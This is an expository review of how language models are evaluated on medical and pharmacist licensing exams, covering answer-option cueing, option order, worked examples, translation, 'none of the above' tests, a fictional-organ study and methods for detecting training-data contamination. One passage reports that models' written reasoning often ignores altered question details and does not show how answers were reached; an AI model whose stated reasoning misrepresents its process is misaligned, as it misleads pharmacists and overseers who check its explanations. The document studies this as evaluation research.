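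*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten open models lost between 6% and 27% of their scores when the answer options were shuffled. These are relative drops in a measure that gives credit only when a model is right in both the original and the shuffled order, so the score can never rise. A model guessing at random would fall from 25% to about 6% without any position bias. The measure is useful for comparing how consistent models are, but it does not show how far ordinary accuracy falls. By this measure, Llama 3 70B (80.3% to 75.3%) was much steadier than Falcon 40B (54.7% to 39.8%).

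Ono and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to favour option 1 on the Japanese pharmacist questions of YakugakuQA. They did not reorder the options, so the effect of this preference on GPT-4o's 83.6% score is unknown, though Guan and colleagues' results suggest that it was small. The printed order is fair for testing whether a model can pass an examination, since human candidates see it too, but an average over several orders is better evidence of what the model knows.

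### What solved examples teach

From 2022 to 2024, researchers treated solved examples as a normal part of testing language models on medical questions. The original scoring program for MMLU puts five of them before each question. Kasai and colleagues used three, as did Ono and colleagues.

Worked examples are most useful for teaching the answer format. In Ono and colleagues' prompt, the first example asks for one sleeping drug and gives the answer as "5", while the second asks for two effects of a heart-failure drug and gives "1,2". Together they show that the reply should contain only digits, with a comma between two answers. This helps older or weaker models a great deal, since they could otherwise lose marks for badly formatted answers to questions they had worked out correctly. Recent models usually follow a written instruction just as well.

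Worked examples can also reveal exam content. The first one includes the fact that lemborexant blocks the receptor for orexin, a signal that keeps people awake. Licensing examinations cover the same drugs, laws and diseases year after year, so an example from one exam may answer part of a question in another. With three fixed examples and thousands of questions, the effect on the total score must be tiny. It could be larger when the tester picks a new set of similar solved questions for each item. Kasai and colleagues reduced the risk by taking their examples from the 2006 physician exam, twelve years older than the earliest exam they tested.

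The answers to the examples can also mislead a model. Guan and colleagues noticed that when the correct answer kept appearing in the same position, the model applied that pattern to later questions. Something similar may explain why three examples pushed MedGemma towards option A. The effect was far smaller in the OpenAI models, where five examples lowered GPT-4o's score on MedMCQA by about one point and left GPT-4o mini's unchanged.

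Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method, in 2023. For each test question, it searched for similar solved questions, had GPT-4 write reasoning for them, asked the test question several times with the options shuffled, and took a majority vote. With this method, GPT-4 scored above 90% on MedQA without any medical fine-tuning. A year later the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did better with a simple prompt, and that adding examples could lower its score. Ono and colleagues, who did not try Medprompt on the pharmacist questions, call the value of such methods still controversial.

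### Asking the model to reason

Chain-of-thought prompts have had mixed results on medical questions. Kasai and colleagues saw no improvement when ChatGPT wrote out intermediate steps on the Japanese physician licensing exams. Xu and colleagues compared chain of thought with direct answers in nine open models across four medical question sets, and the median change was a loss of 0.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Meditron-7B each lost more than ten points, and Meditron's replies often became incoherent. The other six, taken together, hardly changed. Xu's team took the answer letter from the end of each reply, so their result is better evidence than MedGemma's that written reasoning did not help small models of that generation.

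Xu and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They cut a model's reasoning short, deleted or swapped steps, or changed a number, and then had the model continue. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points in eleven of fourteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the models could still see the question, so they may have solved it again.

In another test, the team changed the question instead. One item asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the team replaced "acute" with "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across eleven open models, the reasoning failed to mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, because two doctors who reviewed 197 of the changed questions found the original key still defensible in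 nearly all of them, but leaving the change out of the reasoning is harder to justify. A pharmacist checking a model's answer should not assume that its explanation shows how the model reached that answer.

Two of the eleven models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had been trained to reason before they answer. Their reasoning missed the changed detail, and their answer stayed the same, in 79.5% and 50.9% of cases respectively. Editing their written reasoning changed their accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Reasoning can still raise a strong model's score, and it added nearly 8 points to GPT-5.6's result on text questions in the Polish specialist examinations. Many leading models now reason by default, so telling them to "think step by step" adds little. How much reasoning the tester allows matters more, and a study that doesn't report this setting is hard to repeat.

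Much less is known about how examples and option order affect the leading models of 2026. All the shuffling tests described here used models released in 2025 or earlier. On the 107th pharmacist paper, GPT-5.5 came within a point of a perfect score with a plain prompt and the options in their printed order, so a better prompt could have raised its score by at most a point. A bad prompt or a faulty scoring program could still lower it. The prompt probably still matters for the smaller models that a hospital might run on its own computers.

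### The language of the question

Early models often did better on a question in English than on the same question in another language. In an early study of Taiwan's pharmacist examination, the model scored 54.5% in Chinese and 63.5% in English. The pass mark was 60%, so the choice of language alone could have decided whether it passed.

Kasai and colleagues had ChatGPT translate the Japanese physician licensing questions into English and then answer the translations. Across the six exams from 2018 to 2023, this method earned 57.8% of the points, compared with 54.6% for answering in Japanese. It scored higher in four of the six years but 20 points lower in 2021, and neither method passed the required section in any year. The English scores also reflect any errors ChatGPT made in translation.

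Translating the questions into English can be a reasonable way to find out what a model knows, but it changes the test. Candidates in Japan have to understand Japanese drug names, legal terms and the way patients describe their symptoms, and so would a model working in a Japanese pharmacy. Japanese also took roughly twice as many tokens as English in 2023, which raised the price and left less room for examples. One of Kasai and colleagues' prompts took 779 tokens in Japanese and 447 in English.

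The language gap has nearly closed for the strongest models, at least on Japanese examinations, since GPT-5.5 took the 107th paper in the original Japanese.

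## How much the answer options give away

A multiple-choice item shows the candidate the right answer among wrong ones. People and models can therefore get an item right without being able to answer the question unaided. Testing specialists call this help *cueing*. Researchers have tried to measure it by hiding the options, hiding the question, removing the right answer, or inventing the subject matter. They agree that options can help, but their estimates differ widely. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 27 points without options in one team's test and 4 points in another's.

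### One question, with and without its options

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, print an item that shows most of what options can do. In simplified wording, it reads:

> A scientist watches a muscle cell beating in a dish. Which step is most directly needed for the cell to relax?
> A. Sodium ions flow in  B. Calcium ions flow in from the sarcoplasmic reticulum  C. Calcium ions flow out  D. Calcium ions flow in from outside the cell

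The correct answer is C. Calcium makes the cell contract, and the cell relaxes when its calcium level falls. The sarcoplasmic reticulum is the cell's internal calcium store.

A student who has forgotten the mechanism may still recognise C from a textbook, which is easier than producing it from memory. A student who remembers only that calcium triggers contraction can cross out B and D and choose between the other two. Even a student who knows no physiology can notice that C stands out, because the other three options have ions flowing in, and that B and D are too alike for either to look like the single correct answer. A blind guess is right one time in four.

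The effect of guessing is easy to calculate. If a candidate knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score on items with *m* options is:

> score = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

With four options, someone who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% on average. If that person can also rule out two options on every remaining item, the average rises to 80%.

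Hiding the options removes all this help, but it also removes information about what kind of answer the examiner wants. A good physiologist might correctly reply that a pump returns calcium to the sarcoplasmic reticulum. If the answer key is "efflux of calcium ions", the grader has to decide whether moving calcium into a store inside the cell counts as efflux. If the grader decides it doesn't, the physiologist loses a mark they would have earned had they seen the options.

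### Twelve models without the options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal measured the effect of hiding the answer options. They used 2,576 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets, a bank of American exam-preparation cases. Twelve models answered every question with its four options and then again without them.

Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the models under test, graded the free-text answers. It received the question, the text of the correct option without its letter, and the tested model's answer, which it accepted or rejected.

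The average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, a drop of 31.3 points before rounding. The table shows eight of the twelve models. The last column is each model's published token count, including prompt tokens, divided by the number of questions.

| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points | Tokens per question without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 490 |
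| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 1,950 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 400 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 210 |

The models answered 50.9% of questions correctly without the answer options and 82.3% with them. Blind guessing explains about 12 of the 31 points gained, since a model that can answer 50.9% of questions unaided and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 63%. To reach 82.3%, the models had to pick the right option on about 64% of the questions they could not answer unaided, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

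Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures skill in using the options, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognising the right one. Every model's score fell by at least 23 points without the options, so the direction of the effect is clear. Its size is less certain, because removing the options also changed the test in other ways.

### Why 31 points is too high an estimate

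Some questions make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, and without the list, any true statement about that tooth would answer it. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such items. Cocchieri's team removed them, using GPT-4.1 to judge whether each question could stand alone. This left 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, but only about 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183.

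If 28% of the MedMCQA questions became unanswerable and the models lost every mark they had earned on them, the average over all 2,576 questions would fall by about eight points. This is a rough upper limit on the effect of unanswerable questions. It fits the results, as the average fall was 35.6 points on MedMCQA, about seven more than the fall of about 28.5 on each of the other two sets.

Strict grading may also have lowered the scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian to review 50 of the judge's verdicts, half acceptances and half rejections. The reviewer agreed with all 25 rejections, but with a sample this small, the error rate for rejections could still be as high as about 11%, enough to lower the average score by about five points. The reviewer also had the answer key, so the check mostly shows that the judge compared answers with the key correctly, and is weaker evidence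 that the rejected answers were medically wrong. The paper mentions more lenient grading instructions but gives no scores for them.

Another problem is that some models wrote much less without options. MedGemma 27B then used about 180 tokens per question, including the prompt. The average question is 82 words long, so the model can have written almost no reasoning. With options, it used about 1,600 tokens per question. Part of that difference comes from longer prompts, but the printed examples of multiple-choice answers contain step-by-step reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions but seems not to have used it on the open ones, where its token count was less than a tenth as high. These two models and MedGemma 4B, which wrote almost as little as MedGemma 27B, had the three largest falls in score of the twelve models.

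Two findings weaken the claim that medically trained models rely more on the answer options. The two MedGemma models' scores fell the most, but these models also wrote the least. On the MedBullets questions alone, MedGemma 4B's score fell by 28.4 points, exactly the average.

### The same models under a more generous grader

Cocchieri and colleagues obtained very different results with eleven models on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. GPT-4.1 first reworded each question so that it could stand alone. After the models answered, a judge model, Qwen3-32B, matched each reply to the original option that fitted best. If none fitted, a stronger model decided whether the reply was correct anyway.

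| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The large models lost four or five points. The three small medical models gained between five and ten, perhaps because plausible wrong options had been misleading them. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that GPT-OSS 120B fell from 84.0% to 56.8% and MedGemma 4B fell by 40 points. The question sets overlap but are not the same, and Cocchieri's average weights its three sources equally. Still, a different mix of questions can hardly explain the difference between a 40-point loss and a 5-point gain.

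Grading probably accounts for much of the gap. A judge that can see the options may match a vague reply, such as "the cell has less calcium", to the correct one, which restores some of the help that hiding the options was meant to remove. In a check of 300 such matches, human reviewers agreed with 95.5%, but they were judging the same generous procedure. Cocchieri's team also had the models without a built-in reasoning mode reason step by step. The true loss for a strong model is therefore probably between four and 27 points.

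Nananukul and Kejriwal found that removing the options widened the average gap between each company's larger and smaller model from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so multiple-choice scores made the smaller models look relatively better. In Cocchieri's figures, the gap between the three large and three small models in the table instead shrank from about 25 points to 13. Because these results differ, a hospital that can run only small models on its own computers would have to test candidate models on the kind of answer it wants.

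### Four changes to Polish examinations

Hiding the options is only one way to reduce cueing. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, collected 38,431 questions from Poland's final examinations for doctors and dentists and its specialist examinations for doctors, laboratory diagnosticians and pharmacists. Some were official English versions. Each question had five options. The team made one of four changes to 26,077 of them:

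- Some questions list numbered statements and then offer combinations, such as "1 and 2" or "all of the above". The team deleted the combinations, and the model had to name every true statement.
- Others have options such as "A and B are correct". The team deleted these, and the model had to choose all the correct options that remained.
- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaced the correct option.
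- Questions that could stand alone lost their options altogether.

One question asks which of three statements about the side effects of chemotherapy are true. Statement 1 names the most common blood complication, statement 2 gives rates of fever, and statement 3 limits the use of a preventive drug. The correct answer is "1 and 2", and the other options are "all of the above", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can find the answer without knowing anything about fever rates. Without the combined options, the candidate would also have to judge statement 2.

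Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models (seven Polish, seven general-purpose and seven medical) on the original and altered questions. The average score of the best model, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points on the English questions and 31 points on the Polish ones. These figures cover only the first three changes. The next table shows the changes separately for Qwen3.5-122B and MedGemma 27B, averaged over the five Polish-language examinations.

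| Change | Qwen3.5-122B, original | Qwen3.5-122B, changed | MedGemma 27B, original | MedGemma 27B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement | 73.6% | 47.8% | 54.2% | 22.1% |
| Choose every correct option | 77.0% | 48.7% | 58.0% | 18.4% |
| "None" replaces the right option | 79.8% | 44.9% | 63.0% | 8.8% |

The first two changes remove cues but also make the task longer. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get every statement right on 73% of questions with three statements and 59% of questions with five. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed, because three statements allow seven possible answers and five allow 31, whereas a guess on the original questions had a one in five chance. A fall of about 25 points therefore means that the combined options had hidden gaps in the model's knowledge, not that a quarter of its knowledge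 was illusory.

Qwen3.5-122B lost 24.7 points on the pharmacists' specialist examination, its smallest fall across the seven sets. None of the 21 models was a leading commercial system, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. Lasik's team also looked for signs that the models had seen the questions before and found few.

On the open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% and MedGemma 27B 43.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded these answers, and medical experts also graded 743 answers for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was more lenient overall, accepting 270 of the 743 while the experts accepted 220. Their grades agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

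The disagreements show how a question changes when it loses its options. A senior physician studied 71 answers on which one expert had contradicted seven AI judges, all of which agreed with each other. In 20 of them, the model had answered a reasonable reading of the question that was different from the examiner's. Human experts accepted 19 of these 20, while the AI judges usually rejected such answers because they did not match the key. Three of the questions asked for an incorrect statement, and the models had simply made up false statements of their own. (One expert's unusual marking inflates the count. Without that person's cases, the figure is 7 of 43.)

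The AI judges also made the opposite mistake. In 14 of the 71 cases, the model gave the expected answer but added something wrong. The experts rejected all 14, while the AI judges tended to accept them. An open-ended score can therefore be too low if models often give correct answers that differ from the expected one, or too high if they often add errors to the expected answer.

### When the right answer is missing

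Replacing the correct option with "none" tests whether a model can reject every remaining option. A candidate who knows the answer should be able to do this, but one who had been picking the most familiar-looking option will probably pick the next most familiar.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues gave this test to both ordinary models and models trained to reason. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers" to find out whether high scores come from reasoning or from matching patterns.

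Cocchieri and colleagues included the same change among seven versions of each question. The others were the standard form, an open-ended form, and versions with the correct answer always in position D, with unlabeled options, with options labeled by Roman numerals, and with an instruction to pick the three wrong options. All six models in the earlier table lost the most accuracy when the correct answer was missing. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6% to 64.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 55.2%, and MedGemma 4B from 64.6% to 5.9%. GPT-5-mini answered all seven versions correctly for only 58% of the questions.

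MedGemma 4B scored 5.9%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model can only score that low by avoiding "none". MedGemma 27B did the same on the Polish questions, scoring 8.8% where guessing would give 20%. These low scores reflect a strong bias against that option as well as a lack of knowledge, and the test doesn't separate the two.

A separate experiment by Cocchieri's team, which showed three models the options without the question, suggests how reluctant they are to choose "none". In the version with a missing answer, "none" is always correct, so a model's accuracy equals the share of questions on which it chooses "none". On MedQA this was 3.5% for GPT-5-mini, 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. When GPT-5-mini could see the question, it chose "none" about two thirds of the time across the three question sets. It must have recognised many times that the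 listed answers were wrong, despite its strong initial preference for them.

A bias towards choosing "none" inflates scores. MediPhi, a small medical model, averaged 34.4% on the original Polish questions in this group and 59.7% after the change. Lasik and colleagues attribute the gain to a habit of choosing "none", since the same model fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version of the doctors' final examination. A model that chose "none" every time would have scored 100% on the changed questions. A fairer test would include questions where "none" is a wrong option, so that a model could not do well or badly out of habit.

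Removing the correct option also leaves some questions without a clear answer. Many clinical items ask for the *best* next step or the *most likely* diagnosis. If the best step is removed, the second-best may still be sensible, and a doctor could defend choosing it over "none". A lower score on such items is weak evidence of poor reasoning. The test works better on questions of fact, such as the Polish example that asks for the name of a hernia in a particular place.

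### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Another approach is to make medical knowledge useless and see how well models still score. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in all. The models also translated the questions into French.

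Fourteen models answered the questions without the textbooks. Since nobody had written about the Glianorex before, a candidate who could only guess should have scored about 25%. The models averaged 63.8% overall, 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. Two physicians who had recently taken at least one part of the USMLE answered 100 of the English questions. They scored 27% each and said they had mostly guessed.

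An earlier version of the study, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the result does not depend on one question writer. GPT-4 wrote all the questions in that version, and the models averaged about 67%.

To find out how the models managed this, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to explain its choices. Sometimes it invented facts about the organ. At other times it reasoned by analogy, for example by assuming that an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex would have the same risk factors as real autoimmune diseases. It also used exam technique, favouring the most specific option or the one that looked most like something an examiner would write. The length of the options did not explain its choices.

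Reasoning by analogy is a legitimate skill that doctors also use when they meet a rare disease. To separate it from the other methods, Griot's team removed the question and left only the answer options. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% with the question and 46.5% without it. Guessing would score 25%, so the options alone accounted for nearly half of the model's score above chance.

These figures probably overstate how much the answer options give away on a real licensing examination. Language models wrote the questions, and other language models may be unusually good at spotting how the right options written by a model differ from the wrong ones. Two physicians rated the questions as close to board-examination quality, but their own scores show that they could not see whatever cues the models were using. Professional boards can also try out new items on real candidates before counting them, as the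 NAPLEX does, and drop any that weak candidates keep getting right.

### The options without the question

The same test on real exam material gives smaller but similar results. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and showed three strong models only the four options, the scores were well above 25%:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medical parts of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
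| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8% | 39.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.0% | 36.6% | 48.4% |

On MedQA, models that saw only the options scored 14 to 19 points higher than they would have by guessing. This is surprising because the questions describe a patient at length and the options are often just four drugs or four diagnoses. The models may have used oddities in the wording, as with the calcium item. They may also have worked out the likely question from the options, or remembered it from training. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this last possibility by asking models to rebuild hidden questions from their options.

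The predictions were unstable. Without the question, GPT-5-mini chose correctly on every multiple-choice version of a MedQA item only 1.9% of the time. If it had been recalling memorised answers, its choices should have stayed the same when the labels or order changed, so wording cues and weak hunches are a better explanation for most of them. The figure is partly so low because one version left out the correct answer, and the models hardly ever chose "none".

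A model that scores 90% on the full questions and 44% from the options alone may still use real knowledge, when it sees the question, to answer the items it got right from the options. The options-only score measures how much help the options offer, and comparing the model's scores with the options shown and hidden gives a rough measure of how much of that help it needs.

### When recognising the answer is the job

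A good argument for ordinary exam scores is that human candidates get the options too. When Sato and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 107th pharmacist examination, it saw the same five options as the people who sat the paper in 2022. The ministry sets the pass mark from the scores of candidates who could also recognise the right answer, eliminate wrong ones and guess. If the question is only whether a model would have passed, the options belong in the test, because removing them would hold the model to a harder standard than pharmacists have had to meet.

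People would also lose marks on the altered questions. The teams led by Nananukul, Lasik and Cocchieri did not test people on them, so it is unclear whether a 30-point fall is unusual. The guessing formula implies that a student who scores 80% on a four-option paper knows at most about 73% of the answers. That student would lose at least seven points without the options, even with perfect grading.

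The reply is weaker when someone uses the score to judge what a model knows. On the Glianorex questions, the options helped the models a great deal but didn't help the physicians at all. Two physicians are a very small sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, a person who scored 75% would know more than a model with the same score. People who pass have also spent years answering questions without options, for teachers who would have noticed if they could not.

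Whether a model's reliance on answer options matters depends on the work. Much of a pharmacist's day is spent on recognition. A prescription already gives the drug and dose, and the pharmacist has to notice if the dose is too high or the drug interacts with the patient's warfarin. Choosing a substitute from a hospital's approved list is close to answering a multiple-choice question. A model that can recognise the right drug among five but could not name it unaided may still be useful for these tasks.

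Real lists, though, may not contain a correct answer. A prescription may be wrong in every respect, and every drug on the approved list may be unsafe for a particular patient. The closest exam equivalent is a question with the correct option removed. A tool that almost never chooses "none" on such questions would be bad at checking prescriptions, whatever its score on ordinary ones.

Other work requires producing an answer without options to choose from. A pharmacist may have to explain a customer's rash from the symptoms and a bag of medicines, and a chatbot has to write its own answer when a doctor asks it an open question. An open-ended score is a better guide to performance on this work, provided that clinicians have checked the grading.

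## Whether models have already seen the questions

A model may also do well on an examination because its training data included the questions or their answers. This contamination is hard to measure because the companies behind the strongest models do not publish that data. The best direct estimate, based on American and Indian questions, is that contamination adds a point or two to a score. But the estimate depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check, and if one is wrong, the true figure could be several times larger.

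### How exam questions reach training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so published examination questions can enter that text in several ways, sometimes with the answers.

Japan's health ministry publishes its pharmacist exam papers and the official answers in separate documents. The answer document lists only question and option numbers, so a model trained on both would not see the text of a question alongside its answer. Preparation websites put the two together. Yakugaku Lab, where Ono and colleagues got the YakugakuQA questions, also provides commentaries. A commentary that explains why an option is right probably teaches a model more than the answer key does.

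Lasik and colleagues measured how often exam questions appear online with their answers in Poland, where a CAPTCHA restricts access to the official questions. They searched the web for each question in the autumn 2023 final examination for doctors and had GPT-5-mini read the best match. Of the 194 pages it read, 169 contained the question, and 36 of those also gave the right answer. Many of the others were paid study sites that hide the answer, while some of the 36 were free flashcard sites. For the specialist examinations, which have far less study material, the search found no page with both a question and its right answer. The team looked only at the top result for each question, so answers may be more widely available than they found.

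Exam questions can also enter training data through datasets made for testing models. In December 2024, EQUES put YakugakuQA on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each record holds a question, its options, the answer and the commentary. EQUES describes the data as only for evaluating models, but the licence lets anyone copy and reuse it, and a program that gathers text in bulk will not exclude it because of that description.

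Some question sets also include questions meant for training. MedQA has 12,723 American questions, of which 1,273 form the test, and developers are allowed to train on most of the others. Training and test questions can overlap, though. Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs of questions with identical stems among the 303 in MedBullets, and Lasik and colleagues note that questions in the Polish final examination recur from year to year, sometimes in slightly different words. The answers to MedMCQA's test questions are private, so researchers usually test models on its validation questions, whose answers are public.

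The last route is the specialist text that developers use to turn a general model into a medical one. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that after such training, models reproduced 10% to 20% of the 30-token passages tested from some medical collections. If a collection includes past exam papers, a model trained on it may be able to repeat parts of them.

### What went into JPharmatron

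Ono and colleagues also trained a pharmaceutical model, JPharmatron, and tested it on YakugakuQA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B further on journal articles, drug package inserts, government documents and English research abstracts. They also trained one version on Japanese web pages. To choose these pages, they had a larger model rate a sample for pharmaceutical relevance and educational quality, then trained two classifiers to apply the same ratings to the rest. They kept 904,651 documents, all with an educational rating above 3 out of 5.

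The filters would have favoured any pages of past pharmacist questions with explanations in the collection, because such pages are both pharmaceutical and educational. Ono and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the training text, but they do not describe removing exam questions or checking the text against YakugakuQA.

| Version | Accuracy on YakugakuQA |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the extra training | 53.9% |
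| JPharmatron, Japanese pharmaceutical text | 60.7% |
| The same plus English abstracts | 54.8% |
| The same plus Japanese web pages, duplicates removed | 62.0% |

The version without English abstracts or web pages scored 60.7%, so most of JPharmatron's gain doesn't depend on the web pages. But adding web pages and removing duplicates raised the score of the version with English abstracts by more than seven points. Leaked questions, good teaching material or the removal of duplicates could each explain that rise.

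The test questions also influenced JPharmatron indirectly. To help it follow instructions, Ono and colleagues merged it with a general version of Qwen2.5-7B. They compared four ways of merging by their scores on YakugakuQA, which ranged from 57.2% to 60.7%. The highest is the published score for the version trained only on Japanese pharmaceutical text. Choosing a model by its score on a test makes that score slightly too high, even if no test question was in the training data. The effect here is too small to change the main comparison, since even the lowest-scoring merge beat Meditron3, a medical model of the same size, which scored 54.1%.

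### How the 107th paper aged

Kunitsu chose the 107th pharmacist paper, held in February 2022, because the training data of the GPT-4 version available in April 2023 ended in September 2021. Nobody had published the questions before that cutoff, so GPT-4 could not have learned them. This assumes the stated cutoff is accurate. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a stated cutoff does not list every document a developer used, and that the training data may include some later text.

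The exam doesn't offer the same protection with newer models. When Sato and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on it in June 2026, the questions and answers had been public for more than four years, and YakugakuQA had been available for eighteen months. They write that they cannot rule out contamination. They also tested only one year's exam, so they have no comparison with a newer one such as the 111th, which was held in February 2026 and had been public for only four months.

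Kunitsu's test is therefore the one in the series least affected by models having already seen the questions. The test with the highest scores is among those most likely to be affected. Some of the rise to 99.1% could come from memory, but nobody can tell how much from the scores on this exam alone.

### Searching for the text

The most direct check is to search the training data for long passages that match the test. This requires access to the data, which rules out most commercial models. A search for identical wording also misses translated or rephrased questions, while a looser search can flag material that is only similar.

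In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested four ways of detecting contamination, mainly on four open models and three sets of questions about medical images. Their audit shows how a loose search goes wrong. These question sets are not licensing examinations, but similar methods can be used on exam questions.

Xu, Wu and Ryu compared the test images with 1.85 million figures from published medical papers. In the SLAKE set, 19.8% of the images had a very close match by one measure and 4.2% by a stricter one. The researchers looked at all 20 images flagged by the stricter measure and found that nearly all the matches were the same kind of scan, from the same angle, of a different patient.

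Testers who cannot see a model's training data can ask the model to reproduce exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the first half of each of 180 medical questions and asked them to finish each one exactly. In one version of the prompt they named the dataset, which should help a model that has memorised it, and in the other they said only that it was a medical exam question. The completions were equally close to the originals with both prompts. Of the 2,160 completions for each prompt, only 10 were nearly word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 when it did not.

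This test can miss contamination because a model may remember that a patient with certain symptoms has a certain disease without being able to recite the question. It can also indicate contamination where there is none, because exam questions often end in standard phrases such as "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?"

A more revealing version hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. Many plausible wrong options could fill the gap, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 recovered the hidden option exactly in 57% of cases on MMLU. This is much stronger evidence of contamination than anything found for the medical exams covered here.

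### Membership tests and the need for a control

Membership tests use the probabilities a model gives to each token. Text from the training data tends to contain fewer very improbable tokens, so one common test, Min-K%++, looks at how a model rates the least probable tokens in a passage. Another test checks the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a dataset should find it about equally probable in any order, but one trained on the published file may find the published order more probable. Xu, Wu and Ryu shuffled each dataset 10,000 times and calculated:

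> p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published order) ÷ 10,001

A small p-value suggests that the model has seen the file. Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities these tests need, so Nananukul and Kejriwal had models complete questions instead.

The audit's most useful step was adding BLIP-2, an older general image model that is very unlikely to have seen the medical questions. A method that flags BLIP-2 as contaminated is almost certainly detecting something else.

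| Method | Sign of contamination | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images | A test image closely resembles a published figure | Did not depend on comparing models, but the matches showed different patients |
| Question order | The published order is unusually probable | Useful, with one false alarm |
| Min-K%++ compared with other models | One model's scores are far above the median of the others | Unreliable, since BLIP-2 gave the same signal |
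| Shared top questions | Models have the same 25 highest-scoring questions | Unreliable, since BLIP-2 gave the same signal |

The comparison with other models failed because some models give low scores to everything, which pulls the median down and makes the remaining models look as though they have memorised the questions. Looking for questions shared between two models' top 25 also failed. On SLAKE's 1,061 questions, chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one question, so a large overlap looks suspicious. But BLIP-2 overlapped with the medical models just as much, probably because some answers are easy for any model to predict.

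The order test also flagged one model on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, but BLIP-2 gave nearly the same result. PathVQA groups questions from the same slide, so each question may help a model predict the next. The signal disappeared when Xu, Wu and Ryu arranged the questions differently.

The order test's clearest result was on a public copy of another set, OmniMedVQA. All five models tested, including the medical model MedGemma, assigned unusually high probability to the published order, but BLIP-2 did not. Xu, Wu and Ryu advise treating the text of that copy as contaminated. This is good evidence that models learn from shared copies of test datasets.

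### Comparing papers before and after the cutoff

If a model scores higher on exams published before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorised the earlier exams. *Test of Time* (2025) describes this comparison as widely used. *Performance of Large Language Models in Supporting Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (2025) uses only the dates, rating each model's risk of contamination by whether its cutoff falls before, just after or well after the release of a 2024 medical examination. This rating is a sensible warning, but it doesn't measure any effect on the scores.

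Scores are hard to compare mainly because some exams are harder than others. Both exams in Kunitsu's study came after GPT-4's cutoff, so contamination should not have affected either. GPT-4 still scored about three points lower on the text-only items of the 108th exam than on those of the 107th, and its pharmacology score fell from 37 out of 39 to 29 out of 38. If the cutoff had fallen between the two exams, a researcher could have mistaken that drop for evidence that GPT-4 had memorised answers to the earlier one.

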